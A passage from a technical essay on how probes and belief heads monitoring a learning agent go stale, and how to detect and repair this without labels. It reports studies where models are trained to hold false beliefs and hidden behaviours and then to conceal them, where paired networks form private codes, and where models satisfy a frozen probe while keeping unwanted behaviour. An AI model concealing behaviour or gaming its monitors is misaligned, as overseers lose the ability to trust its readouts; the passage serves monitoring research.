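That drop in accuracy could mean two things. If the policy also relies on the colour, the robot believes red doors are locked, and the head correctly reports a mistaken belief. If the policy relies on the click, the head reports only the colour of the handle. An engineer would have to correct the robot in the first case and the readout in the second, but can't tell the cases apart by accuracy, which is the same in both.

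A readout that is faithful to a mistaken agent can become unfaithful when further learning improves the agent. A robot that avoids red doors loses reward in the new building, so its policy gradually learns to rely on the click. The head receives no labels to correct it, so it continues to follow the colour.

### A new belief or a changed readout

A belief readout should change when the agent learns something. If the caretaker starts to unlock doors twice as often and the robot learns this, the right estimate a minute after a click falls from 0.68 to 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60. A working head should now output 0.60, even though this differs from its old answer, and a head that still outputs 0.68 is stale even though it looks stable.

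*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) builds this requirement into an experiment. It compares the probability a probe assigns to a statement before and after the preceding premise changes. If the probe reads degrees of belief, its output should approximate the model's probability for the statement given the premise. The experimenter knows what should change because they chose the premise, but nobody has a list of what should change in an agent that learns in use.

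Researchers who deliberately teach a model false beliefs have a partial list of its false beliefs. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, trained models on synthetic documents that present invented things, such as a company called Nexus Research, as real. They compared two methods. Native training fine-tunes the finished chat model on the documents. Grafting fine-tunes the earlier base model on them, then adds the resulting change in weights to the chat model. They applied both to two chat models, using four sets of documents that each also taught a hidden behaviour, such as self-promotion.

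The researchers tested what a model believed by asking questions such as "Is Nexus Research real or fictional?" and comparing the probabilities of the two answers. Native training raised the average probability that Qwen3-14B gave to the targets being real from 25 to 95 percent, and grafting raised it to 98 percent. As a side effect, which the researchers call reality drift, the model also began to accept made-up names that the documents never mentioned, such as Orrenhaus Labs. The probability it gave to such names being real rose from 6 percent to 60 percent after native training and to 23 percent after grafting.

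Nutter and colleagues also fitted linear truth probes to the unmodified chat models and applied the frozen probes to the trained models. The table gives the probes' average AUC for telling real things from fictional ones. A second stage of training, called concealment here, taught the models to hide the new behaviour.

| Model | Unmodified | Grafted, after documents | Native, after documents | Grafted, after concealment | Native, after concealment |
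|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

The fall to 0.65 doesn't prove that the probe went stale, because even a perfect readout would lose AUC if the model acquired false beliefs. If a model has come to believe that Orrenhaus Labs exists, for example, a faithful readout should give that statement a high score, which the test against the truth counts as an error.

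The grafted Qwen models provide clearer evidence that the readout itself changed. Between the two stages, their answers went from 23 to 22 percent for made-up names, from 91 to 89 percent for real things, and from 29 to 25 percent for well-known fictional names. Over the same stage, the frozen probe's AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.83, regaining nearly all it had lost. A change in belief big enough to explain that recovery should have changed the answers more. This inference is tentative because the figures are averages over four versions of the model, and answers are only indirect evidence of what a model believes.

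The two measures also differ on which beliefs changed. In Qwen's answers, native training left confidence in real things at about 91 percent and raised belief in made-up ones. The researchers found the same pattern when they sampled whole replies and had another model judge them. On linear truth probes, belief in made-up things rose only from 45 to 50 percent, while belief in real things fell from 76 to 60. Both measures show a narrower gap between real and made-up things, but someone who relied on the probes would conclude that the model had become less sure of real things, such as Marie Curie.

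A uniform shift in the probe's scores could reconcile them. If scores for made-up things had risen by 21 points, scores for real ones had stayed the same, and every score had then dropped by 16 points, the result would be the observed changes of +5 and −16. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* found this kind of shift when it moved a probe from plain statements to a chat format. The probe's direction still worked but its offset had changed, so the paper reports differences between scores rather than the scores themselves.

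Llama-3.3-70B is harder to interpret. After native training, it gave made-up names a 71 percent chance of being real, up from 21 percent, yet the frozen probe's AUC fell by only 0.02. The published averages fit two explanations. The probe's scores may have kept their order while moving closer together, and truth probes did show the average gap between real and made-up things shrinking from 29 to 11 points. The probe may also track what is true more closely than what the model would answer, as in the case of the mistaken agent.

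### A belief layer that the policy reuses

The policy's gradients pass through a belief layer and push it towards carrying any signal that improves the action. Suppose the robot's layer outputs a single number for whether the door is locked, but information about whether the battery is low would also improve the policy's actions. After training, the layer could output 0.9 for a locked door with a low battery and 0.8 with a full one, and 0.2 and 0.1 respectively for an unlocked door. The AUC is still 1.0, and rounding the number still gives the right answer, but the difference within each pair reflects the battery level.

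The belief loss penalises this use of the number, but nothing does once the labels are withdrawn, and the battery may be worth more reward than the lock. BCMAAC's context vector could be reused in the same way.

*Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a policy uses the outputs of such a layer to mean what their labels say. Its *concept policy models* defend a goal in a game of tag. A layer predicts concepts such as the attackers' positions, their strategy and whether an opponent is in range, and the policy acts on these predictions. The network learns from both reward and true labels. In the hard version, the policy receives only the predicted concepts. In the soft version, it also receives a residual vector for other information, and training reduces the correlation between this vector and the concepts.

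The researchers then overwrote individual concepts. In simulation, setting "in range" to true made a defender much more likely to attempt a tag, and setting the attackers' strategy to "left" or "right" moved the defenders to that side. So while labels were present, the policy used these parts of the layer roughly as the engineers understood them.

Real robots were a harder test because they move differently from simulated ones and the layer mispredicted several concepts. The hard model won 25 percent of its games. When the researchers replaced its predictions with the true values, it won 95 percent, so the policy could still use correct concepts and wrong predictions caused most of the losses. The same replacement lowered the soft model's win rate from 10 percent to zero.

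The soft model may have failed because it was given only three of the five concepts and lacked the opponents' positions and orientations. When the researchers corrected just those three concepts in the hard model, it won only 20 percent of its real games, even though it had no residual vector. The missing concepts could therefore explain the soft model's failure without its residual vector, which nobody could correct. The evidence is also limited because each policy played only 20 real games.

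Doering and colleagues' *BDIBottleneck* (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention) has a belief layer that the network's output barely uses. The final part of the network predicts a pedestrian's destination from the predicted preferences and beliefs and a summary of the path so far. The network is an observer trained on correct answers, not a policy trained on reward, but the destination loss reaches the belief layer in the same way.

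Doering and colleagues edited the predicted beliefs halfway along each path so that the pedestrian's actual destination appeared closed. In the simulator, pedestrians never choose a place they believe is closed, so the correct probability for that destination is zero. The network lowered this probability by an average of only 0.015 for familiar pedestrians and 0.024 for new ones. When the researchers grouped the episodes by pedestrian, the effect became borderline for familiar pedestrians but remained clear for new ones. Replacing the predicted preferences moved 0.13 to 0.34 of the probability towards the new type of destination.

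Shuffling the belief values hardly changed the predictions, and a network trained without the belief layer predicted destinations about as well. This is partly because few places in the task are ever believed closed. Beliefs influenced the predictions more when the researchers added more false ones, but the effect stayed small. A belief layer can therefore lie on the path to the output and still fail the condition of use, because the information needed for the prediction reaches the output another way.

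The belief layer's accuracy also declined during training, even though it received labels throughout. Its F1 score for false beliefs peaked at 40.4 percent and had fallen to 33.3 percent by the checkpoint the researchers kept. They attribute the decline to the growing influence of the destination loss. If they are right, training on a task can weaken a belief layer even under supervision. However, these scores come from validation episodes, so the decline could also reflect overfitting from 300 passes over 2,040 training episodes. A separate analysis on test episodes gives an F1 of 39 percent, which makes the decline less certain.

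### Private codes between parts that learn together

Neither experiment showed a belief layer turning into a private signal. Dingeto observed private signals in a different system, where two networks learn to communicate in ordinary words. One network, the verbalizer, describes a language model's hidden state in a sentence. The other, the reconstructor, tries to recover the hidden state from that sentence. Training rewards the pair for a good reconstruction, whether or not the sentence is true.

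In one synthetic story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer produced a sentence about Mia at the market with a mirror, and the reconstruction scored 0.94, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto then changed one word at a time. Replacing "market" lowered the score by 0.10 and replacing "mirror" lowered it by 0.11, so the reconstructor depended on both false words. Replacing the correct word "Mia" lowered it by only 0.01. The sentence also said that Mia went on to paint, an activity the model couldn't know about at that point in the story, and the score depended on that word too.

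Dingeto calls such wording a private code, and it appeared in all five standard training runs. To check that the code was specific to the pair, Dingeto gave the sentences to a separately trained reconstructor. In the places where codes had appeared, the share of claims that the reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent. The reconstruction still depended on true claims, so the separate reconstructor wasn't simply worse. No codes appeared in the five runs where the language model was trained with heads that kept the chosen facts readable.

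An engineer who reads a belief layer's output as the probability that a door is locked is in the same position as the separate reconstructor. The engineer knows only the original label, while the policy has learned alongside the layer and can adapt to changes in what its output means. A readout can also lose its meaning when its score becomes a training target. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that models quickly learn to satisfy a frozen probe while keeping the unwanted behaviour.

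The training order in Dingeto's experiment resembles label withdrawal, because the verbalizer first had supervised training on correct descriptions and was then trained for reconstruction. But the language model stayed fixed throughout, and the correct descriptions probably included events that its hidden state could not yet contain, which would have taught the verbalizer to guess. A belief layer whose labels covered only what the agent could infer might be less prone to private codes.

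## Detecting a stale readout without labels

A stale belief head keeps producing definite answers without crashing or returning an error. The robot can also keep earning as much reward as before, because the policy's own weights have kept up with the trunk. An engineer who watches only reward and error logs may therefore see no change. Duan calls the failure "invisible without remeasurement", and remeasuring a readout normally requires labels.

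Some other signals need few or no new labels. They work best when the engineer prepares for them before the labels run out.

### A sound starting point

Every check for staleness compares the readout with its earlier state, so the earlier measurement has to be right. Training loss is not a reliable measure when the fact is rare. Dingeto's heads for 512 words, for example, reached a low loss without making anything readable. If one lock in a hundred is jammed, a head that always outputs 0.01 for "jammed" doesn't distinguish jammed locks from working ones, but its average loss is only −0.01·log 0.01 − 0.99·log 0.99, or about 0.056. A calibrated head that is 90 percent sure of every answer about a common fact is useful, but its loss is 0.325, about six times as high.

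Correcting for rarity raised a fresh probe's AUC for Dingeto's 512 words to between 0.97 and 0.99, but the model's next-token loss then rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats. An engineer who trusted the uncorrected loss would have approved a readout that had no signal to begin with, so later checks would have found no decline.

### The same histories, before and after

When the labels stop, the engineer can store a set of histories together with the hidden states and head outputs they produced. The engineer can then isolate the effect of new weights by running the same histories through each later version of the trunk. This requires storage and the ability to replay old observations, but no new labels.

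Comparing the frozen head's answers to the same histories at different points in learning is more useful than measuring how far the hidden states have moved. That distance is a weak guide, since Tsatsos found probes that still worked after rotations of more than 30°. In the two-number example, the head's outputs have exactly the same distribution at 30° and 60°, but half of the individual answers have flipped. Comparing the answers in pairs detects these flips, while comparing the distributions would miss them.

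If the engineer also kept the simulator's labels for the stored histories, those labels are still correct, because the agent's later learning doesn't change whether a door was locked in a past episode. The engineer can use them to score the frozen head and to fit a fresh probe to the new hidden states.

Stored histories, however, reflect only the old policy, the old building and the caretaker's old habits. A head can still work on them and fail in corridors the robot has only recently started to visit. A robot that has correctly learned that the caretaker now unlocks doors more often may also score slightly worse on these histories.

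New inputs also move hidden states, even if the weights stay the same, so comparing old hidden states with those from current use can't replace the replay. Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with Gemma-2-2B-it in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*. The model had to mark online comments with any of five labels, such as toxicity or insult. The researchers fitted linear probes for these labels while the model worked from a plain instruction. They then changed the context by rewriting the instruction, adding learned vectors at the input, or supplying learned vectors to every attention layer.

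The old probes' average F1 over comments was 0.77 to 0.83 under the plain instruction and 0.16 to 0.73 under the new contexts. Probes refitted to each context scored 0.74 to 0.80. This pattern looks the same as misalignment after further training, but the model's weights had not changed.

When Aleksandrov and colleagues added neutral padding, text of matching length that nobody had optimised for the task, the old probes again became less accurate. At one middle layer, the average cosine similarity with the original hidden states was 0.96 for padding and 0.90 for the rewritten instruction. Yet padding made the model worse at the task and the rewritten instruction made it better, so distance didn't indicate whether a change was harmful. A robot that moves to a building with longer corridors, and so builds up longer histories, could show the same apparent drift without any weight updates.

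### Shifts in the outputs

Keeping a histogram of the head's outputs takes less memory than storing histories. If the average output for "locked" rises from 0.5 to 0.7, something has changed, but a working head would also produce higher outputs in a building where more doors are locked. The histogram can also miss a real failure, as the identical distributions at 30° and 60° show. A shift in the histogram is therefore a reason to check more closely, but a stable histogram is no evidence that the readout still works.

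Radar detectors also have to work in changing conditions without new labels. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compares two estimates of a detector's error rate. The first, based on average confidence, was more sensitive to shifts in the detector's predicted labels. The second measures how far the predictions are from the label frequencies in the training data, and it mostly stayed within 0.1 of the true error rate. The second estimate would help the robot only if the share of locked doors were still about the same as in the simulator.

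### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Other methods estimate accuracy itself from unlabelled data. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) use labelled validation data to choose a confidence threshold such that the share of cases below it equals the classifier's error rate. On new data, the share of cases below the same threshold is the estimated error rate. Say the robot's head is 95 percent accurate in the simulator, where 5 percent of its answers have a confidence below 0.62. If 15 percent fall below 0.62 in a new building, the estimated accuracy there is 85 percent. On image and language benchmarks, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

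Garg and colleagues also prove that no such method can work for every kind of change. Unlabelled data can determine a classifier's accuracy only if we assume something about how the labels relate to the new inputs. Suppose a head answers "locked" exactly when the robot hears a click. In the simulator, the robot hears a click at 60 percent of doors, and the head is right 80 percent of the time. In a new building, the robot hears a click at 75 percent of doors.

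Perhaps more doors are locked there, while locked and unlocked doors click as often as before. Then 75 percent of doors must be locked, and the head is right at 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 85 percent of all doors. Alternatively, the robot may meet more doors that click, while the chance that a door is locked is still 75 percent after a click and 12.5 percent after silence. Then the head is right at 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.875 = 78 percent of doors. The robot hears the same thing in both cases, but the head has become more accurate in the first and less accurate in the second.

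Later work finds the same limit. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that if the distribution shift is unrestricted, a classifier's scores for the correct answers can change while every label-free observation stays the same. According to the review in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), methods in this field commonly assume that the relation between inputs and labels hasn't changed.

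Garg and colleagues assume a fixed classifier, but when a belief head sits on a learning trunk, the trunk is part of the classifier and keeps changing. In the two-number example, every answer is right at 30°, so a threshold set there has to be at or below 0.37, the smallest size of any output. At 60° and 90° no output is smaller than 0.37, so the estimated error stays at zero even though half the answers are wrong.

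The method does better with erosion, because a fading signal usually makes the head less confident. In the noisy version of the example, the head starts with an error rate of 2.3 percent. When the signal has shrunk to a quarter of its original size, the method estimates 14 percent, but the true rate is 31 percent. The estimate would raise an alarm but understate the error.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

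Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use several models instead of one model's confidence. They tested hundreds of image classifiers on familiar images and on shifted ones, such as photographs with added fog. They measured each classifier's accuracy and also how often each pair gave the same answer, which requires no labels. On many benchmarks, accuracy on the shifted images followed a straight line when plotted against accuracy on the familiar ones, after both had been transformed by Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Where this happened, agreement followed almost the same line. An engineer can therefore fit the slope a and offset b from agreement alone and compute

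Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a·Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b.

For a newly collected test set with the same ten classes as the old one, the line estimated from agreement had slope a = 0.857 and intercept b = −0.205. A classifier with 95 percent accuracy on the old set has Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645, so its predicted value on the new set is 0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205 = 1.20, which corresponds to an accuracy of 88.6 percent. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.9 percent.

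The engineer can also check whether the agreements lie on a line. They did on eight benchmarks, and the full method's average error was about 2 percentage points or less on seven of these and 3.9 on the eighth. On images of cancer tissue and photographs from wildlife cameras there was no clear line, and the average error was about 5 points. Garg's method was off by about 12 points on both.

The full method needs at least three models, which can be checkpoints saved during a single training run. Checkpoints gave an average error of 2.2 points on one benchmark and 3.6 on another, compared with 1.1 and 2.1 for separately trained models. Using checkpoints is attractive for an agent that keeps learning, because it produces them anyway. But Baek and colleagues took theirs from ordinary training with labels, which updated the output layer along with the trunk, whereas a frozen belief head stays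 fixed while the trunk changes.

Several belief heads on the same trunk would be another source of models that takes little compute. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested linear classifiers on a frozen image model. Classifiers that differed only in the order or selection of their training data agreed too often on shifted images, which made the estimates less accurate. On corrupted images, the average relative error was 37 percent with different orders and 36 percent with different selections, compared with 15 percent with different random starting weights. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023), a mathematical analysis of simpler networks, predicts that the pattern fails for models that share weights.

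Heads that share a trunk also go stale together. If three heads read the first coordinate in the two-number example, then at 90° they all report the corridor lights and agree perfectly.

Disagreement can also mislead when researchers use it only to set an upper limit on the error. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) tested image classifiers on deliberately perturbed images. At the highest attack rate, the actual error was 36 percent, but three disagreement-based upper bounds were 15, 20 and 29 percent. All three bounds had held on the unperturbed images.

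### Comparing the readout with the agent's actions

If the policy depends on the fact, the robot's route is evidence of its belief. Suppose the robot goes back through a door whenever it estimates that the lock is more likely off than on. The engineer can record how often the robot's choice matches the head's output. If they matched 95 percent of the time when the labels stopped and now match close to 50 percent of the time, either the head no longer reads the estimate behind the choice or the policy now bases the choice on something else. The engineer needs the earlier rate for comparison because a head and a policy can differ even with labels, as with Rabinowitz and colleagues' sluggish agents.

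This test doesn't work for facts that the policy ignores, such as whether door B is locked, and the agent's representations of those facts are the most likely to erode. The match can also fall because the managers moved the charger, which changes the robot's route but not its belief. A good match doesn't establish accuracy either, since the head and the policy may both rely on red door handles. With a belief layer, the match can stay high even after the policy has turned the layer's output into a private signal, because the policy acts on that output whatever it means.

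Dingeto tried a related comparison in the synthetic stories. A monitor raised a flag whenever a fresh probe contradicted the verbalizer's description of the hidden state with more than 90 percent confidence. For a model trained without heads, all 27 flags were correct, but the monitor missed the other 706 false statements about facts that the hidden state could have contained, largely because the probe's confidence seldom reached the threshold. In Pythia-160M trained with heads, a similar monitor caught 93 percent of the false statements, and 87 percent of its flags were correct.

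Those probes were new, so Dingeto could trust them over the descriptions. If a probe may be stale, a contradiction between it and a description is only a reason to investigate, because either could be wrong.

### Changing the evidence or the hidden state

An engineer can test a head without labels by creating cases where the right response is known in advance. For example, the engineer can replay a stored history in which a door clicked, but with the click removed. A working head's output should fall from 0.75 to 0.125, the probability of a lock after silence. The engineer can also change something that should make no difference, such as the corridor lights. In the two-number example at 60°, switching the lights flips the head's answer, which reveals the changed meaning. Changing the battery level would reveal the same problem in a belief layer that has started to encode the battery level.

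These tests need a simulator or editable recordings, and they only reveal correlates that somebody thought to vary. They also assume that a click still means what it did before. If the new building's locks are quieter, a head that passes them may still be inaccurate there.

To find out whether the robot uses the state that the head reads, the engineer has to edit the hidden state. For example, the engineer might raise the head's output from 0.2 to 0.8 this way, then check whether the robot turns away from the door. Random edits of the same size provide a baseline, as they did for Allchin's automata. Because the test deliberately causes mistakes, it should be run on a copy of the agent in a simulator.

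An engineer who edits hidden states using only an average direction could wrongly conclude that the policy doesn't use the belief. Aleksandrov and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect of an adapted prompt by changing hidden states under the plain instruction. Adding the average shift across many comments worked no better than adding a random vector of the same length. But when they compared pairs of adapted prompts, giving each comment its own shift at a late layer closed 92 percent of the gap between the models' next-token predictions for one pairing and 83 percent for another.

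A readout can also be accurate even when no edit has much effect, as with Dingeto's supervised words. If the engineer has a fresh probe, they can therefore learn more by comparing edits along its direction with edits along the old head's direction. If only edits along the fresh probe's direction change the robot's actions, the robot still uses the belief, but the old head no longer measures it accurately.

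### Choosing which readouts to recheck

A developer with hundreds of readouts can't collect labels for all of them after every update. Duan tested whether standard statistical models could predict which monitors would go stale by estimating the change in each monitor's AUC. These predictors used only information available before anyone evaluated the updated model: the monitor, layer and type of update, the probe's original performance, and how the classes were arranged in the original hidden states.

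For the main tests, Duan held out whole groups of cases, such as every case with one monitor or one family of updates, and compared the predicted order with the actual one using a rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relation. The best predictors scored between 0.67 and 0.72 in the four kinds of test. Much of that came from simple regularities, since lookup tables that predicted the average change for similar cases already scored 0.58 to 0.64. Duan had set the standard for success at 0.05 above the best lookup table. The predictors met it in three of the four kinds of test, but beat the best table by only 0.03 when the held-out group was one of the two language models.

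When only 30 percent of the monitor and layer combinations could be rechecked, using the predictors to choose them found up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than using a lookup table or choosing at random. Duan describes the purpose as "triage, not certification", because a low predicted risk doesn't show that a monitor still works.

The predictors also need past updates whose effects someone has measured with labels. Each of Duan's eight training runs had a definite purpose, such as safer refusals. A robot that learns a little every hour doesn't have separate updates like these, so it is unclear how well this approach would work for it.

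### How many labelled cases it takes

In the end, a small number of new labels can settle what the other signals only suggest. The engineer can put the current robot back into the simulator, or wait until the robot tries a door and the lock is revealed. To detect a fall in accuracy from p₀ to p₁, the normal approximation gives the required number of independent cases as

n = [(z_α·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β·√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]².

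Let p₀ be 0.95 and p₁ be 0.85. For a one-sided test with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a 90 percent chance of detecting the fall, z_α is 1.645 and z_β is 1.282. This gives n = [(1.645 × 0.218 + 1.282 × 0.357) / 0.10]², which is about 67. The engineer would sound the alarm at seven or more errors. An exact calculation for that rule gives a false alarm rate of 5.0 percent and a detection rate of 89 percent.

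Smaller declines take many more cases to detect, about 221 for a fall from 95 to 90 percent with the same error rates. The cases must also be independent, so 67 time steps in front of the same door count as roughly one. Repeated checks add false alarms, so an engineer who runs this test every week on a sound readout has a 93 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

Labels from the robot's own attempts are a biased sample because they mostly cover doors that the head classified as unlocked. If the head is now wrong on 5 percent of those doors and 25 percent of the ones it classifies as locked, its accuracy over equal numbers of each is 85 percent. Measured only on the robot's attempts, its accuracy would still be about 95 percent. Having the robot try a few doors at random would reveal the problem.

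The 67 cases are enough to show that accuracy has fallen, but not to explain why. A linear probe on a hidden state of 256 numbers can almost always fit 67 cases perfectly, even if the labels are random. A new probe therefore needs many more labels, a much simpler form, or the stored histories with their old labels.

### Reading the results together

No single result in the table below identifies the problem. A real change of belief is especially easy to mistake for staleness. The table describes each case on its own, but a readout may show a mixture after long further learning.

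| Test | Misalignment | Erosion | Changed meaning | Real change of belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen readout on new labelled cases | Less accurate | Less accurate | Usually less accurate, but not always | More accurate if the new belief is true, less if it is false |
| Fresh probe on the same cases | As accurate as before | Less accurate than before | Could be either | Usually as accurate as before |
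| Frozen readout on stored histories | Answers change for no reason in the evidence | Answers often become less confident | Answers follow another fact, such as the lights | Answers change only where the new belief applies |
| Match between readout and actions | Falls if the policy uses the fact | Falls, or the policy no longer uses the fact | Falls, but may stay high for a belief layer | Stays about the same |
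| Edits to the hidden state | Only the fresh probe's direction changes the relevant actions | Neither direction has much effect | The old direction has no effect or changes unrelated actions | The old direction works as before |

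## Repairing a readout or keeping it valid

Training a new probe takes many labels, but the engineer may be able to repair a misaligned head without any. *Realignment* translates new hidden states back into the format that the old head can decode.

### Translating new hidden states into the old format

Realignment takes four steps:

1. When the labels stop, the engineer stores a set of reference histories and the hidden state hᵢ that the trunk computes for each one.
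2. After further learning, the engineer runs the same histories through the current trunk and records the new hidden states hᵢ′.
3. The engineer fits an *affine map*, which is a matrix W plus an offset b, from the new states to the old ones by least squares, as Filus and colleagues did for their image classifiers.
4. From then on, the engineer passes each new hidden state h′ through the map and gives the result, W·h′ + b, to the frozen head.

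In the two-number example, a 90° rotation turns the hidden state (s, c) into (−c, s). Four reference histories, one for each combination of lock and lights, are enough to find the map that turns (h₁, h₂) into (h₂, −h₁). Applying this map restores (s, c), so the frozen head is right every time.

The reference histories have to be varied. If the lights were on exactly when the door was locked, s and c would always be equal, and many maps would fit equally well. The map with the smallest weights estimates s as (h₂ − h₁)/2. This equals (s + c)/2, which is zero whenever the lock and the lights disagree. With 256 numbers in the hidden state, the engineer needs at least 257 reference histories to determine the map, and more to average out noise.

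For a linear head, the map and the head combine into one formula:

w·(W·h′ + b) + k = (Wᵀw)·h′ + (w·b + k).

The realigned head is therefore another linear head on the new hidden state. Least squares would give the same head if the engineer skipped the map and fitted a new head directly to the old head's sums, w·hᵢ + k, on the reference histories. Realignment needs no true labels because it uses the old head's outputs instead. The full map is still useful when several readouts share a layer, because it only has to be fitted once for all of them.

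### Results on stale probes

Duan fitted one map for each combination of model, update and layer, using prompts that were not in the test data. In the repair experiment, 111 of the 216 cells were stale enough to need repair, and the maps repaired all of them. For the privacy monitor, 51 of the 54 cells needed repair, compared with only 9 of the 54 for the refusal-compliance monitor.

A repair counted as successful if it regained at least half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC back above 0.70. This standard is lenient, but the two monitors that needed the most repairs recovered almost completely. The privacy monitor had lost 0.13 to 0.15 of AUC, and realignment brought it back to between 0.853 and 0.861 (0.855 before the updates). The harmfulness monitor returned to between 0.954 and 0.958 (0.951 before). These are the best label-free results, so an operator who has no labels for comparing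 maps might do slightly worse.

Duan also tried replacing the fitted map with a random rotation, and with a map fitted to shuffled pairs, in which the old and new states came from different prompts. Both made the probes perform worse than using no map, so the recovery depended on pairing old and new states from the same prompt. Duan had prepared more demanding repairs, from recalibrating the scores to retraining the probe with labels, but did not need them in any cell.

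Dingeto's fitted maps restored all nine failed readers, apparently three that had gone stale during further training and six that Dingeto had moved between separately trained models. Storing the 7,000 or so old hidden states for such a fit takes only about 7 megabytes at four bytes per number. Using a simpler map to save data may leave much of the damage unrepaired, since maps limited to one or four directions recovered almost none of the lost accuracy and even a full rotation recovered only about half.

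A linear map can also become less effective as learning continues, as it did in some of Filus and colleagues' classifiers.

### When the agent's belief has changed

Realignment uses the old head's answers about the reference histories in place of labels. This is valid only if a working head would still give those answers, so realignment assumes that the agent's beliefs about those histories have not changed.

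Suppose that in the simulator a red lamp above a door meant the door was locked, and a green lamp meant it was unlocked. In the new building the meanings are swapped, and the robot has learned this from reward. Let r be +1 for red and −1 for green. The robot's hidden state, whose first number is its estimate of the lock, used to be (r, c) and is now (−r, c). The format has not drifted, so the frozen head still reads the first number correctly. For a red lamp it reports "unlocked", which is what the robot believes and is also true.

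An engineer who realigns this head anyway pairs old states (r, c) with new states (−r, c). The best map reverses the sign of the first number and fits with zero error. The realigned head then outputs "locked" for every red lamp, which is the robot's old belief. The repair has broken a working readout, and the engineer can't detect this from the fitting error.

In practice, lamps would matter in only some histories. Suppose a fifth of the reference histories contain a lamp, and the rest contain only a click or silence, whose meanings haven't changed. If the map can use only the first number, the best multiplier is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. This is still positive, so the head continues to report the new belief.

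But the hidden state probably encodes the lamp's colour as well as the conclusion the robot draws from it. If a third number in that state equals r when there is a lamp and 0 otherwise, the map can recover the old estimate exactly by adding 2r to the new one. For a red lamp this gives −1 + 2 = +1, or "locked". A linear map can therefore undo what the robot has learned more easily when the hidden state contains more information.

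The engineer could leave out every history with a lamp, but the fit would then contain no information about how the trunk now encodes lamps. If the format of that part of the hidden state had drifted too, the map could mistranslate it. Someone would also have to know which beliefs had changed. It is safer to run the frozen head with and without the map and collect labels where the answers differ. In this example, checking a few doors with red lamps would show which answers are correct.

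Neither Duan's nor Dingeto's results test this assumption. What the model has learned since doesn't change whether a prompt contains a phone number or which object a story mentions, so the old answer remains correct. The models that Nutter and colleagues taught to treat an invented company as real would be a harder test. Realigning a truth probe on statements about that company could make the probe classify the company as fictional again, even though the model's belief had changed.

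### Probes that ignore affine changes

An engineer can also avoid fitting a map by training the probe on quantities that no affine change can alter. One way is to describe each hidden state by its relation to the reference states. Let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of the current hidden states over the reference histories, and let aᵢ be the current state for history i. The probe's inputs are

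zᵢ = (h − μ)ᵀ·Σ⁻¹·(aᵢ − μ).

Suppose further learning changes every hidden state from h to M·h + v, where M is an invertible matrix. The differences h − μ and aᵢ − μ are both multiplied by M, and Σ becomes MΣMᵀ. The factors of M cancel, so every zᵢ and the probe's answer stay the same. The engineer has to rerun the reference histories after each update, but doesn't need the old hidden states.

A simpler version uses the cosine similarity between the hidden state and each reference state. Rotation leaves this similarity unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others changes it. Since rotation accounted for only about half of the loss in Dingeto's models, a probe based on cosines would probably have gone stale there too.

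A probe whose output is unaffected by any affine change also misses some changes it should report. In the lamp example, the change from (r, c) to (−r, c) is affine, so this probe would still output "locked" for a red lamp. An ordinary frozen head's output would have changed to match the robot's new belief.

### Why no map restores eroded information

A map can only use information that the hidden state contains. If a locked door and an unlocked door produce the same hidden state, every map gives the same output for both.

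The same limit applies when noise hides a weak signal. In the noisy version of the two-number example, the frozen head is right 69 percent of the time when the signal has shrunk to a quarter of its size. Multiplying the first number by four restores the signal's size but also quadruples the noise. The number's sign doesn't change, so the accuracy stays at 69 percent. Realignment also could not bring back the facts that Dingeto's reconstruction training removed from the hidden states.

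The engineer can look for this problem without labels by leaving some reference histories out of the fit and checking how well the map predicts the old head's answers on them. Poor predictions may mean erosion, a change too complicated for an affine map, or new beliefs. Good predictions show that the old answers can still be computed from the new hidden state, though those answers may no longer be right.

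### The readout's own answers as labels

*Self-labelling* uses the head's latest answers, whereas realignment uses the answers it gave when the labels stopped. After each stretch of learning, the engineer records the head's current answers and refits the head to them. This works with recent histories, including ones from new buildings, so the engineer doesn't need an old reference set.

In the two-number example, refitting the head to its own answers corrects it after a 30° rotation but makes the error permanent after 60°. The refit works at 30° because the hidden states form four separate points, which leaves a gap around the head's boundary, and a wide-margin fit moves the boundary away from the nearest points. If noise fills the gap, a fit based only on matching the old head's answers can return that head unchanged, because it already matches them perfectly. Self-labelling therefore works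 best when locked and unlocked doors produce well-separated clusters and no cluster has crossed the boundary since the last refit.

Errors can also compound over repeated refits. If each refit reverses one answer in a hundred at random, each head agrees with the one before it 99 percent of the time, so every step looks safe. But agreement with the original head after n refits is (1 + 0.98ⁿ)/2, which is 91 percent after 10 refits and 68 percent after 50. With realignment, the engineer can avoid this build-up by fitting every new map directly to the hidden states stored when the labels stopped.

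The robot's actions are a more independent source of labels. If it goes back only through doors it believes are unlocked, each choice gives a label for its belief, and the head's mistakes don't affect the next set of labels. But this works only for beliefs that guide the robot's choices, and each label is a yes or no instead of a probability.

### Keeping the belief loss running

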